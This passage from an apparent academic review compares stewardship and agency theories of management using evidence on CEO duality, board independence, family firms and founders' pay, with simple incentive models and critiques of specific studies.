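Principals can try to avoid this by choosing their partners carefully, but motives are hard to see. Krzeminska and Zeyen describe Dialogue Social Enterprise, a German organization whose blind guides lead visitors through exhibitions in complete darkness. It lets independent partners open exhibitions under its name. Its founder, Andreas Heinecke, calls himself "the worst salesman" because he tells candidates the most unpleasant facts at the first meetings, including how little money they are likely to make. On average, two years pass between first contact and a signed contract. By 2015, twenty years after the organization began franchising, its partners were running 23 exhibitions.

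Heinecke's method is clever because it makes the offer unattractive to anyone who mainly wants money. It would be hard to copy when hiring the head of a large company, because the high pay gives a selfish candidate good reason to sit through the unpleasant facts.

### Identification, altruism and enlightened self-interest

Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson define stewards as people who get more satisfaction from serving the organization than from serving themselves at its expense. They explain that stewards also need an income, and that stewards believe working for the organization's ends will meet their own needs. Cribb sums up the reasoning as "if the organisation does well, its members will do well". Alone, this reasoning is enlightened self-interest, and a manager who relied only on it would stop serving the company as soon as doing so no longer benefited them.

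Suppose a chief executive will retire next month on a fixed pension. She discovers a flaw in a product that will start to injure customers in about five years, when nobody will connect it with her. If she is motivated only by enlightened self-interest, she has no reason to fix it. If she identifies with the company, she will want to fix it because the company's disgrace would feel like her own, even in retirement. If she is altruistic, she will want to fix it for the customers' sake.

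If the company could not fix the flaw and had to choose between warning customers and keeping quiet, the altruist would warn them, while the executive who identifies with the company might keep quiet to protect it. Identification therefore differs from altruism because it is directed at a group that includes oneself and is rewarded by pride in that group's success. It can still involve caring, since the executive values the company's success for its own sake.

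The company, however, is not the same as its shareholders. A manager who loves a company may fight a takeover that would profit its shareholders, because the company would disappear into a larger one. Shareholders who trusted him because of his devotion would find that he was devoted to the company rather than to them.

Morela Hernandez gives a more demanding account in *Toward an Understanding of the Psychology of Stewardship* (2012), defining stewardship as the extent to which a person willingly puts aside personal interests to protect other people's long-term welfare. By this definition, a manager who gives up nothing to serve the company has not shown stewardship. She does not require complete selflessness, because stewards may find the work rewarding and expect others to treat them the same way.

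Hernandez also describes how organizations can lead people to act like this, by sharing responsibility for important decisions and letting people find rewards in the work itself. Members then start to consider how decisions affect others, think further ahead and grow attached to the organization. This leads to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own to look after, whether or not one legally owns it. A gardener may feel this about a public park. People who feel it act as stewards, which helps maintain the arrangements that produced the feeling.

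In an earlier work, *Stewardship* (2007), Hernandez used a survey and a controlled experiment to study how leaders encourage stewardship in their followers. She expected leaders who fostered a sense of belonging to strengthen their followers' moral courage (roughly, their readiness to do what is right when it is hard), but the direct effect was negative. Hernandez suggests that people who feel part of a group may leave difficult moral decisions to the other members, much as people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. She proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs its own test. But the finding counts against the assumption that stronger identification always makes people better stewards.

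Hernandez's dissertation also extends a steward's duties beyond stockholders to customers and the community. This may make for better leaders morally, but it gives shareholders less reason to trust that a steward will put their interests first. For example, a chief executive who closes a profitable but polluting factory to protect its neighbours is a steward in Hernandez's sense, even though the closure costs the owners money.

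### Whether a steward is just another agent

Albanese, Dacin and Harris (1997) objected in *Agents as Stewards* that stewardship theory was unnecessary. In their view, a steward is simply an agent whose interests happen to align with the principal's, a special case that agency theory already covers. Eisenhardt's remark about firms without goal conflict supports this view.

Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson replied in the same journal that the two theories are distinct because they start from opposite assumptions about managers' interests and lead to different advice about how to treat managers.

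A small change to the earlier model of effort and pay helps to show who is right. Suppose the manager values each dollar that the owner gains at *k* times a dollar of his own. A self-serving agent has *k* = 0, and a manager with *k* = 1 values the owner's money as much as his own. If he receives a share *b* of the output, a unit of extra effort brings him *b* and brings the owner 1 − *b*. He therefore works until

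*e* = *b* + *k*(1 − *b*).

Assume that he dislikes risk only to his own pay, and count the surplus as before, as output minus the costs of effort and risk. The best share is then

*b* = (1 − *k*)² / ((1 − *k*)² + *r*σ²).

With *k* = 0 this is the old formula. The table gives the results for *r*σ² = 1, as before.

| Weight on the owner's gain *k* | Best share *b* | Effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
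| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A selfish manager should receive half of the output, while one who cares half as much about the owner's money as about his own should receive a fifth. A manager who cares equally about both (*k* = 1) needs only a salary, and he and the owner together get the whole surplus of 0.5. An economist can describe stewards, and even derive the stewardship theorists' advice to pay them a salary, by adding only *k* to the standard model, so Albanese, Dacin and Harris are right as a point about logic.

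But the model treats *k* as fixed, whereas "Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management" (1997) says it depends on how the principal behaves. If a bonus or an inspection lowers *k*, the owner should use less of either than the formula recommends. Economists can add this effect to the model, and some later did, calling it crowding out, but agency theory as it stood in 1997 gave boards no reason to expect it.

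Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson sometimes go further and write that a steward will not trade the organization's interests for his own. If they mean that he would refuse however much he would gain, no value of *k* can describe him, and he falls outside agency theory. But such a steward is hard to believe in. Jensen and Meckling's view that people will give up a little of any good thing for enough of another seems closer to the truth, even for very loyal people. The remaining distinction therefore rests on two factual claims, that many managers give substantial weight to the organization's aims and that this weight rises when owners trust them. Agency theorists could accept both without giving up their mathematics, though they would have to change much of their advice.

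### Agents and stewards as ends of a scale

If caring comes in degrees, sorting managers into two types is of little use. Martin and Butler (2017), in *Agent and stewardship behavior*, propose placing the self-serving agent and the steward at opposite ends of a continuum. They call for a questionnaire or similar measure to locate chief executives along it, so that researchers could predict how executives at different points will behave and test those predictions. Caers, Du Bois and colleagues (2006), in *Principal‐agent relationships on the stewardship‐agency axis*, had already applied a similar idea to nonprofit organizations.

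Stewardship theory would be easier to refute if researchers scored executives with a questionnaire before observing their behaviour. At present a researcher can call an executive a steward after seeing that he behaved well, and then explain the good behaviour by his stewardship. An earlier score would rule that out, but chief executives would know which answers sound better, and self-serving executives would have the most reason to give them.

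A single score may also hide changes over time. *When Agents Become Stewards* criticizes stewardship theory for looking at the relationship at one moment, even though people learn from each dealing with one another and may change as a result. A new chief executive might start near the selfish end of the scale and move towards the other end as the board gives him more freedom, or he might become more selfish after the board breaks a promise. Researchers would have to measure the same people several times to detect such changes.

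A single scale also cannot capture every motive that matters to a principal. Krzeminska and Zeyen note that nonprofits can come into conflict with people who are more devoted to their clients than to the organization's mission, like the compassionate doctor at the charity's hospital. Describing her motives would take at least two measurements, one of how much she favours herself and another of how far her unselfish aims match those of the people she works for.

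## What company boards, executive pay and shareholder returns show

Researchers testing agency and stewardship theory on real companies mostly studied CEO duality, where one person is both chief executive and chair of the board. Duality is easy to observe, because companies publish who holds each job, and the two theories make opposite predictions about it. The chair runs the meetings at which the board judges the chief executive, so agency theorists expect shareholders to earn less under duality, while stewardship theorists expect them to earn more.

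Agency theorists also expect companies to do better when more directors are independent of management and when executives' pay depends on results. Stewardship theorists expect both to help less.

### Opposite results in the same year

In *CEO duality and organizational performance* (1991), Rechner and Dalton followed 141 corporations for six years. Those with an independent chair consistently did better on several performance measures.

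Donaldson and Davis, by contrast, tested CEO duality using shareholder returns and return on equity. Their results failed to support agency theory and gave "some support" to stewardship theory.

Even if companies earn more when the chief executive also chairs the board, that does not show that the dual role caused the higher earnings. Boards may have given the chair to chief executives who were already doing well.

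Return on equity, a year's profit as a percentage of the shareholders' money in the company, is also an imperfect guide to how well managers have served shareholders. Suppose a company with $100 million of shareholders' money and no debt earns $12 million a year, a return of 12%. If it borrows $50 million at 6% and pays the cash out to its shareholders, profit before tax falls to $9 million but return on equity rises to 18%. The managers have not run the business any better, and the shareholders' remaining stake is riskier.

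### Whether duality suits some industries

Boyd (1995), in *CEO duality and firm performance*, proposed that each theory might be right about some industries. He expected duality, where the chief executive also chairs the board, to help where resources were scarce, sales were volatile or competition was complex, because a powerful chief executive can respond faster. Speed matters less in calmer industries, so he expected the danger of the chief executive abusing that power to matter more there. Among 192 companies in 12 industries, the link between duality and performance varied in both size and direction with these conditions.

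*CEO Duality and Firm Performance Revisited* (Mohammadi, Basir and Lööf, 2015) repeated the test on 11,474 Swedish firms, measuring each firm's return on assets two years later. Firms with duality did better on average, and the difference again depended on the industry's conditions. The study controlled for many other influences, including the chief executive's education, experience and ownership of the firm. But it included firms with as few as eleven employees, so the result may not carry over to large companies with scattered shareholders, which concern agency theorists much more than small family businesses do.

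Krause and Semadeni (2013), in *Do Boards Think and Act Like Organization Theorists?*, found that S&P 500 companies did the opposite of what Boyd's model recommends. Either their boards are making expensive mistakes, or the model leaves out something that matters to them.

Even if Boyd is right, his argument is about speed and offers little evidence about loyalty. A self-serving chief executive who wants to keep his job also has good reason to respond quickly to a crisis, and he too may do it better without having to persuade a separate chair. Good results under duality therefore support the stewardship theorists' advice about structure more than their view of motive.

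### The average across many studies

Dalton, Daily and colleagues (1998), in *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance*, pooled 54 studies of who sat on company boards and 31 of who chaired them. They found little evidence that either was systematically linked to financial performance, even when they separated the studies by company size and by the measure of performance.

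Three years later, Rhoades, Rechner and Sundaramurthy (2001), in *A Meta-analysis of Board Leadership Structure and Financial Performance*, used 22 samples covering 5,751 companies and reported that having an independent chair did have a significant influence on financial performance, which varied with the context of the study. "Significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a single sample of that size, a correlation of about 0.026, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, would be significant but would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. So both teams could be right if the link is real but too small to matter much.

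More recent work gives better estimates of the size of these correlations. *Australian board composition and performance* (Alzoubi, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 27 Australian studies of duality and 45 of board independence. *Agency Theory and Corporate Governance in China* (Mutlu, van Essen and colleagues) pooled 81 Chinese studies and calculated the correlations before and after allowing for other differences between companies.

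| Correlation with company performance | CEO duality | Board independence |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.006 | −0.002 |
| China, simple correlation | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| China, allowing for other differences | 0.004 | 0.039 |

Only the last figure for board independence is statistically significant.

If returns on equity have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and half of all companies combine the jobs of chief executive and chair, the Australian correlation of −0.006 means that companies with duality earn about 0.18 points less than the others. The margin of error runs from 0.87 points less to 0.48 points more, so an average effect of two or three points looks very unlikely. However, a shortfall of 0.87 points would cost the shareholders of a company with $10 billion of equity $87 million a year, so the studies don't rule out an average effect that shareholders would care about.

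US findings are similar. FCLTGlobal's *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (2026), published by a nonprofit that promotes long-term investing, reports that 46% of S&P 500 companies had the same person as chief executive and chair (duality) at the end of 2025. It found no significant difference in ten-year return on invested capital between companies that combined the roles and those that separated them. It also cites research finding that US companies with duality had better returns during the early Covid-19 crash, which fits Boyd's idea that duality helps when conditions change quickly.

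### China as a test of both theories

Stewardship theorists might expect their theory to hold in China, where business relies heavily on personal relationships. Hu and Alon (2014), in *Are Chinese CEOs Stewards or Agents?*, studied 1,036 listed companies between 2005 and 2010 and concluded that stewardship theory fitted them better than agency theory. Companies were worth more if the chief executive also chaired the board or had been in office longer, but both links were weaker where the board had more independent directors. The weaker links are a problem for agency theorists, who would expect independent directors to make a powerful chief executive safer for shareholders.

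But the Chinese average for duality is close to zero, and Mutlu and colleagues found that the link became more negative as the country's markets developed. Peng, Mutlu and van Essen (2025), in *Meta-analysis on board independence and CEO duality*, extended the work to 84 studies and again found no strong evidence that duality does harm. They also found that companies with more independent boards performed better, and that this advantage grew over time.

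This is the best support for agency theory in the research on boards. A plausible explanation is that China requires companies to disclose how their directors vote, so outside directors who let a bad proposal through risk their reputations. Fama and Jensen had used the same concern for reputation to explain why outside directors do their job. But the effect is small, since a correlation of 0.039 accounts for only about 0.15% of the variation that remains after allowing for other differences. The correlation is also with accounting profits, and Mutlu and colleagues found no significant link between independent directors and companies' stock market value.

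Mutlu and colleagues also examined executives' pay and shareholdings. Companies that gave their managers stronger incentives performed slightly better, with a correlation of 0.031 after allowing for other differences. This is consistent with agency theory, but it could also arise because profitable companies can afford to pay more. The researchers cite a Chinese study in which pay and performance influenced each other. They also predicted that the link between incentives and performance would strengthen as markets developed, but it weakened.

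### What boards do with their time

Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance*, pooled 139 studies covering 45,889 firms. They too found the direct correlations between board characteristics and performance too small to be meaningful, so they looked at what boards do. Directors can focus on monitoring managers or on helping them with advice, contacts and other resources. Companies whose boards put more weight on helping tended to take more strategic risks and perform better, while a focus on monitoring could limit risk-taking.

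The results from Hasija and colleagues fit stewardship theory, but they don't show that the managers were loyal. Directors probably monitor more closely when a company is in trouble, and the trouble would then explain both the monitoring and the poor results. Agency theorists can also explain the results. A manager with only one job to lose is already more cautious than shareholders would like, and a selfish one who expects the board to blame him for failures will be even more cautious. The results still give boards a reason to be careful about how they monitor.

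### Boards choose their own structure

Yu (2022), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, reviewed 314 studies of who leads the board and attributed their conflicting results to differences in measures, samples, research designs and how they handled endogeneity. Endogeneity is the possibility that a company's structure depends on its performance, or on something else that affects performance. It is probably the most serious of these problems, because boards do not choose their chairs at random.

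*Board Antecedents of CEO Duality* (Wang, DeGhetto and colleagues, 2019) pooled 297 studies from 32 countries or regions and found that more independent boards were more likely to let the chief executive also chair the board. One explanation is that directors who can already monitor the chief executive feel less need for a separate chair.

This could hide harm from duality. For example, companies with strong boards might earn 12% with a separate chair and 10% with duality, while companies with weak boards might earn 10% and 4%. If the strong boards allow duality, perhaps to keep a chief executive whom competitors want to hire, and the weak boards insist on a separate chair, both groups earn 10%. A researcher who compared them would see no difference, although duality lowers every company's return by at least two points.

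The bias could also go the other way. Mejía-Amaya, Pombo and López-Iturriaga (2025) studied 4,600 companies in 37 countries and found that those with more independent directors, and those that did better on the stock market, were more likely to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. If successful companies tend to separate the jobs, a simple comparison will make duality look worse than it is. Researchers could correct for the bias if they knew its direction in their own sample, but these two studies suggest that they can't assume it.

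In an ideal market, every board would choose the structure that suited its company best, so no company could gain by switching. Companies with and without CEO duality might then earn about the same, even if the wrong structure would have ruined some of them. Iyengar and Zampelli (2009), in *Self-Selection, Endogeneity, and the Relationship Between CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, point out that if companies do choose their structure to maximize performance, researchers should be able to find signs of it with suitable statistical methods.

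*The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality* followed companies in which a new chief executive served under a separate chair for a while and then took over that job as well. The researchers concluded that boards combine the jobs partly because they have learned privately how good the chief executive is. Afterwards, the companies' accounting performance did not decline compared with that of similar companies. Share returns began to decline after two years in industries where companies closely resemble each other, but not in more varied industries, where directors have more to learn about a chief executive. The researchers found no evidence that agency problems had led to the change, though they warned that a chief executive could become entrenched later. This is better evidence than a simple comparison because it separates the board's reasons for granting power from what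 happens once the chief executive has it.

### From returns to motives

If researchers solved all of these problems and proved that duality has no effect on the average company, Alzoubi and colleagues suggest that the result would challenge both theories, although they warn that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A zero average would count against the view that nearly all chief executives will exploit the chair, and against the view that nearly all will use it well. But the average could be zero if some exploited the chair, others used it well, and their effects cancelled out.

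Let *p* be the proportion of stewards among chief executives. Suppose that duality adds *g* points to the return of a company with a steward and takes *l* points from a company with a self-serving agent. The average effect is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

If half of chief executives are stewards and *g* and *l* are both 2 points, the average is zero. It is also zero if 95% are stewards, *g* is 0.2 points and *l* is 3.8 points. An average of zero is therefore consistent with selfish chief executives being common or being rare but destructive. If they are rare but destructive, Williamson's case for precaution would be strong, even though stewardship theorists would be right about most people. Alzoubi and colleagues found more variation between studies than chance would normally produce. A mixture of stewards and selfish chief executives might produce such variation, though differences in how researchers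 measured performance could also contribute.

Returns can also be misleading about an individual's motives. A selfish chief executive may make shareholders rich because he wants to be famous for success, while a loyal one may lose their money through bad luck, poor judgement or loyalty to someone else. Mutlu and colleagues cite the argument that some Chinese chief executives who also chair the board act as stewards of the state. If so, they might sacrifice profits to protect local jobs, and the poor returns to shareholders would not be evidence of selfishness.

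Duality is also a poor measure of how much freedom a chief executive has. Some companies with a combined chief executive and chair have a strong lead independent director who can organize the others against him, while some separate chairs are old friends of the chief executive and never object. Researchers therefore can't learn from job titles alone what happens when nobody checks a chief executive. In Social Science Space (2013), Dalton and Aguinis argue that weak measures of this kind make small effects likely in most research on companies, even before researchers collect any data.

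### Evidence that could separate the theories

Acquisitions are more informative than overall returns because they can make a chief executive richer while making shareholders poorer. Wang (2022), in *CEO Power and Acquisition Performance*, pooled 85 studies and found that acquisitions turned out worse when the chief executive also chaired the board. They turned out better when the chief executive owned more of the company, as agency theorists would expect, and when the chief executive had been in office longer. The last result fits the stewardship view that managers come to identify with a company over time, but it may also reflect boards dismissing chief executives who made bad acquisitions.

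The result for duality counts against the stewardship theorists' advice that the chief executive should chair the board. It is weaker evidence against their view of motive, because a separate chair can also talk a loyal but overconfident chief executive out of a mistake. To tell selfishness from overconfidence, researchers could add the data Bakke and colleagues used on which executives had bonuses for increasing their company's size. If duality leads to worse acquisitions mainly where the chief executive has such a bonus, selfishness is the more likely explanation. If the acquisitions are equally bad without the bonus, unchecked overconfidence is more likely. The test would be imperfect, since some executives without a bonus may still enjoy running a bigger company.

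Changes in the law could help with the problem of boards choosing their own structure. From 2001, China required listed companies to fill at least a third of their board seats with independent outside directors, and the average share rose from 6% that year to 34% in 2005. Researchers could compare companies that had to add many independent directors with those that already had many. They would have to allow for China's other reforms in the same years, and for the possibility that some new directors were independent only on paper.

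Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure the effect of a structure but not show why managers responded as they did. Researchers would also need to know something about the managers beforehand, perhaps from the kind of questionnaire that Martin and Butler want. But both sides could accept a finding that stewards do well under duality and selfish managers do badly, so it would not settle their dispute, which is about how many managers of each kind there are and whether controls make loyal managers more selfish.

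Answering that last question requires following the same people over time. Suppose a new law makes chief executives who had scored as loyal give up chairing the board, and researchers then track these executives' private use of company aircraft, which the new chair does not oversee. If stewardship theorists are right that suspicion erodes loyalty, private use should rise. Under the standard agency model, in which motives are fixed, it should stay about the same.

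## How people behave when they are trusted instead of controlled

A company's results depend on much more than its managers' motives, so some researchers have looked more directly at how people behave when their employer trusts them. They have run experiments, surveyed bosses and their staff, and studied how much pay executives will accept.

### Decisions in the laboratory

In *An Empirical Exploration of Decision-making Under Agency Controls and Stewardship Structure*, Tosi, Brownlee and colleagues (2003) had people make investment decisions in a laboratory, because researchers can only infer from company records how managers make decisions. Some participants worked under agency controls, which combined monitoring with incentives tied to the organization's goals, and others under the looser arrangements that stewardship theorists recommend. Those under agency controls invested more in the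 options that maximized the organization's profits.

Agency theorists would predict this result, and it avoids a weakness of the research on boards, because the experimenters set the controls themselves. But it doesn't show that the people without controls were selfish. People can also infer from an incentive tied to profit that the owners want profit. Without one, a loyal person might think that a good company should also protect jobs, and invest accordingly. Experimenters could distinguish selfishness from misunderstanding by telling everyone that the owners care only about profit and including an option that pays the participant at the organization's expense. Only selfish participants would choose that option when nobody was checking.

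An average can also hide opposite reactions. Suppose that under agency controls, selfish people put 20 percentage points more of the budget into the most profitable option, while stewards put in 10 points less because they resent being distrusted. If a third of the participants are stewards, controls still raise the average by 10 points. Experimenters would have to measure people's motives beforehand to detect the stewards' reaction.

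It is also doubtful that a short task can produce stewards. Stewardship theorists rely on identification with the organization, which usually takes years to develop, and laboratory participants have only just encountered theirs. Removing the controls gives them freedom but no reason to feel loyal. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how newcomers behave than to how a chief executive behaves after thirty years at the company. It still counts against the broader 1991 version of stewardship theory.

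### Controls and contact in family firms

Madison, Kellermanns and Munyon (2017), in *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms*, studied people who already worked together. They mailed questionnaires to 2,024 family firms found through business students, community forums and the press. In 77 firms, the chief executive, a family employee and an employee from outside the family all replied. On average, these firms had 64 employees and were 36 years old.

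The researchers measured agency controls by asking employees how closely the firm's leader monitored them and asking the chief executive whether the firm had a board and incentive pay. They measured stewardship governance by asking employees how often family members and other staff met, telephoned each other and socialized. The chief executive also rated the staff's behaviour and the firm's growth compared with its competitors. The researchers then divided the firms into four groups, and the table gives each group's average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

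| Agency controls | Contact between family and staff | Unproductive behaviour | Commitment | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2.15 | 5.65 | 5.43 |
| High | Low | 2.09 | 5.93 | 4.50 |
| Low | High | 2.74 | 5.12 | 4.79 |
| Low | Low | 1.92 | 5.93 | 4.57 |

Unproductive behaviour, the researchers' measure of self-serving conduct, was highest in firms with a lot of contact and few controls. Performance was best in firms with a lot of both. Each of these groups differed significantly from the other three.

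Self-serving behaviour was lowest on average in firms with weak controls and little contact between staff and family, although the differences among the three groups with the lowest averages were too small to be significant. Madison and colleagues write in their summary that it was lowest where contact and controls were both high. Weak controls went with more slacking only when staff and family also spent a lot of time together, which is awkward for agency theorists, who would expect the most slacking wherever controls are weak.

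The researchers suggest that frequent contact gives opportunists information and influence they can use for themselves. But their figures also show that firms with high contact and few controls had the most generations of the family working in them, so the chief executives may instead have been complaining about idle relatives.

The measures are a bigger problem. An owner can come to the staff picnic and still check every invoice, so contact is not the same as trust. Low productivity is not the same as selfishness either. The chief executives rated productivity on three statements, including that everyone is busy and there is little idle time. A dental practice with too few patients would score badly on that statement even if nobody was shirking, and an embezzler who worked late every night would score well. The chief executives also rated the whole workforce, and those who monitored it least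 may have known least about it.

Only 192 of the firms contacted (9.5%) returned at least one questionnaire, and only 77 (3.8%) returned a complete set. Late repliers gave much the same answers as early ones, which is mildly reassuring. But an owner on bad terms with his staff would probably not have handed them a questionnaire about how he runs the firm. The researchers also warn that behaviour may have influenced the controls, for example if owners began monitoring after they caught people slacking.

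### A correlation with the wrong sign

For the commitment scores, the chief executives rated four more statements, including that employees feel the organization's problems are their own. Madison and colleagues use these scores to measure steward behaviour. They report a correlation of +0.69 between steward behaviour and unproductive behaviour, which would mean that chief executives tended to see less productive workforces as more committed.

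In the table's group averages, the group with the most unproductive behaviour has the lowest commitment, and the two groups with the highest commitment have the least unproductive behaviour. A correlation of +0.69 between the two scores could fit these averages only if the scores rose together very closely within the groups, which is hard to believe. It is much more likely that somebody reversed the commitment scores by mistake before calculating the correlation, and that the true figure is −0.69. Chief executives who thought their staff hard-working would then also have thought them devoted, as expected when the same person rates both.

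The same mistake would overturn one of the study's main conclusions. Madison and colleagues report that steward behaviour was lower where agency controls were stronger and higher where there was more contact. But the group averages imply commitment scores of 5.79 in firms with strong controls and 5.55 in firms with weak ones, and of 5.38 in firms with a lot of contact and 5.93 in firms with little. Both differences are the reverse of the published results. Until someone rechecks the data, the study is not good evidence that monitoring makes employees less loyal. The results for unproductive behaviour and performance do not have this problem.

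### Measuring stewardship with questionnaires

Davis and colleagues tested the 1997 model on people much closer to those it describes. They surveyed chief executives and directors at 100 listed US companies and matched the answers from each company. Asking directors too was sensible, because few chief executives would call themselves selfish. But directors may be too generous to someone they helped appoint, and a skilful opportunist would try to impress them.

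Davis and colleagues found three predictors of stewardship, which implies that the chief executives' scores on the measure differed. If the survey measured loyalty, this is evidence that they were not all equally loyal or equally selfish.

Neubaum, Thomas and colleagues wrote in *Stewardship Climate Scale* (2017) that no earlier study had used a validated measure of stewardship, one checked for consistency and for whether it measured what it was supposed to. They developed one by surveying 846 managers and subordinates at 221 firms in the United States and Australia. Family firms had a stronger stewardship climate than other firms, and firms with a stronger climate performed better, apparently because they were more innovative. However, a climate is a feature of the workplace, so a selfish manager can work in a firm with a strong stewardship climate and may find that climate easy to exploit.

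*Stewardship or Agency?* gives a less favourable picture of family firms. Among the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, stewardship was less common where the family had more directors, officers, generations and votes. The proposed explanation is that executives closely tied to the family identify with its interests, so they may invest too little in the company and take money out of it. Members of such a family might answer a questionnaire about loyalty sincerely but be thinking of loyalty to each other, which would bring little benefit to shareholders outside the family.

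### Founders who accept lower pay

People's willingness to give up money is better evidence of loyalty than what they say. Wasserman (2006) reasoned in *Stewards, Agents, and the Founder Discount* that founders would accept lower pay because they identify strongly with the companies they create. He collected data on 1,238 executives at 528 private US technology companies between 2000 and 2002. About 41% were founders.

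Founders received an average of $177,000 a year in salary and bonus, compared with $196,000 for other executives, even though founders were about twice as likely to be chief executive. After allowing for differences such as position, experience, shareholding and company size, Wasserman estimated a founder discount of about $25,000, or 13% of average pay. The discount was about the same when he compared executives within the same company. Of the 290 founders who were chief executives, 77 earned less than someone who reported to them.

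One would expect stewards to accept lower pay, but founders may have little choice. One founder complained to Wasserman that his board did not take his threat to leave seriously, and said that an executive who had not founded the company would have been more convincing. This does not rule out loyalty, since the board could ignore the threat because it believed he was too attached to the company to leave. But he may have been attached mainly to his shares.

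*Employee Compensation in Entrepreneurial Companies* reports that founders earn less cash but have stronger equity incentives than employees who joined later. Wasserman controlled for each executive's percentage ownership, so larger shareholdings alone probably do not explain the lower cash pay. But investors might also use low pay to test founders' confidence in the company. A founder who secretly doubted its prospects would want cash, while one who believed in it would be more willing to wait for the shares to rise in value.

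Founders may also enjoy running their own companies. Wasserman compares them to hobbyists who accept lower profits for the pleasure of owning a winery. Such hobbyists have motives other than money, but they aren't necessarily trying to serve anyone else.

Wasserman found that the discount was about $310 smaller for each additional employee, so about 80 more employees would close a gap of $25,000. He suggests that founders feel less ownership as a company grows and its procedures become more formal. This fits the stewardship theorists' view that controls weaken loyalty. But new investors also bring contractual controls, and the discount was not significantly smaller in companies that had raised money more often. Fewer than 5% of the companies took part in more than one year, so Wasserman was mostly comparing founders of small companies with founders of large ones and could not observe whether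 individual founders became less loyal.

Wasserman (2016) later found a reason to doubt that founders put their companies first. In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, a study of 6,130 American startups, those whose founders still controlled the board or served as chief executive were significantly less valuable than those whose founders had given up control. Suppose a startup is worth $20 million under its founder and would be worth $30 million under somebody else. A founder with 30% of the shares would gain $3 million by stepping aside. If he knows this and stays, he is serving neither his investors nor his own financial interests, and probably just wants to be in charge.

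The comparison does not show that founders made their companies less valuable by staying. Startups need money and skilled people, and founders often have to give up some control to get them. The startups that got these resources may have become more valuable because of them, whoever was in charge.

### Whether stewardship lasts

*The Persistence or Diminishment of Employee Stewardship Behavior*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, examines why some employees continue to act as stewards, putting the common good ahead of their own short-term gain, while others stop. The researchers first gave written scenarios to 222 people. Supervisors with a collectivist outlook admired stewardship more than those with an individualist outlook, and were more willing to reward it with status, such as moral praise or informal authority.

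The researchers then surveyed 302 people in four rounds. Employees whose supervisors gave them status for acting as stewards were more likely to keep doing so or do more. Those whose supervisors said nothing tended to withdraw and put their effort into things that brought more recognition. The 1997 model predicts more stewardship in collectivist cultures, and these results suggest this may be partly because supervisors there are more likely to notice it.

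It is also unclear from these results whether the employees cared about the organization or about status. Someone who helps only while her supervisor praises her is working for a reward, even if it isn't money. But an employee who cares about the organization might also stop helping when the praise stops, because she takes the silence to mean that the company doesn't want her help or because she has to spend the time on work that her supervisor counts. It would be useful to know whether the employees also did helpful things that no supervisor could have noticed, since those who wanted only status would have had no reason to do them.

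Colleagues can also encourage or discourage stewardship. Kang, Peng and Nie (2022), in *Peer Reaction to Manager Stewardship Behavior*, studied how managers react when another manager gives up personal interests to protect the organization. They ran a written-scenario experiment with 200 people and a workplace survey of 221. Peers supported the manager when they thought he was concerned for the organization, but undermined him when they thought he was trying to look good. A sincere steward may therefore be undermined because his colleagues misjudge his motives. Researchers should be cautious about inferring a manager's motives from a few questionnaire answers, since even his colleagues have to guess at them.

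Both studies suggest that how many people in a company act as stewards depends partly on how others treat them. A board that found a loyal manager five years ago and has ignored him since should not assume that he is still loyal. Researchers have also run experiments on whether control itself reduces effort. If it does, boards have another reason to be careful about imposing it.

### How common stewards are

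None of these studies estimates what proportion of managers are stewards. Davis and colleagues looked for what predicts stewardship, and *Stewardship or Agency?* compares how common it is in different kinds of family company. If stewardship is less common in one group than another, the proportions could be 80% and 90%, or 10% and 20%.

The ratings Madison and colleagues collected come closer to showing how employees behave in general. On average, chief executives rated their staff 5.67 out of 7 for commitment and only 2.22 for unproductive behaviour. But these are opinions about whole workforces, they come only from firms that were willing to reply, and many of the employees had no power to do the kind of damage that worries agency theorists.

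Wasserman provides some of the best evidence that people sometimes accept less money to stay with an organization they identify with. But an average discount of $25,000 could mean that every founder gave up $25,000, or that a quarter gave up $100,000 and the rest gave up nothing. Even the founders who gave up a lot may have done it for shares, for enjoyment or because they had no choice. So the study makes it plausible that some founders are stewards, but it doesn't show how many.

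To properly estimate what proportion of managers act as stewards, researchers would need to choose managers at random, decide beforehand what counts as stewardship, and observe what each manager did when he could safely gain at his employer's expense. The result would depend on how much he could gain. Many people who would return a $20 overpayment might still make a bad acquisition if they personally gained $194,000 from it. Researchers should therefore report the proportion who stay loyal for each amount, and say whether the managers already worked under safeguards.

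Even a careful study could easily miss the rare but destructive managers who worried Williamson. If one chief executive in a hundred would loot the company given the chance, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time. A real survey would probably miss them more often, because people with something to hide have reason not to answer.

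## What it costs to assume the wrong motive

An owner who cannot tell what kind of manager she has hired may make the mistake of trusting a self-serving agent or of controlling a steward. Agency theorists worry mostly about the first mistake and stewardship theorists about the second.

Misplaced trust is easier to notice than excessive control. If a trusted executive loots a company, the loss eventually appears in the accounts and often in the newspapers, but nobody records the improvements that a steward stops suggesting under tight control. Owners who learn only from visible failures will therefore tend to add controls. Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argued in *Bad for Practice* (1996) that controls breed the opportunism they are meant to prevent, and Cuevas-Rodríguez, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman (2012), in *Has Agency Theory Run its Course*, find a similar charge in Donaldson and Davis's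 work.

### How much loyalty a bonus has to destroy before it backfires

In the earlier model of effort and pay, a manager with a share *b* of the output and a weight *k* on the owner's gain chooses an effort of

*e* = *b* + *k*(1 − *b*).

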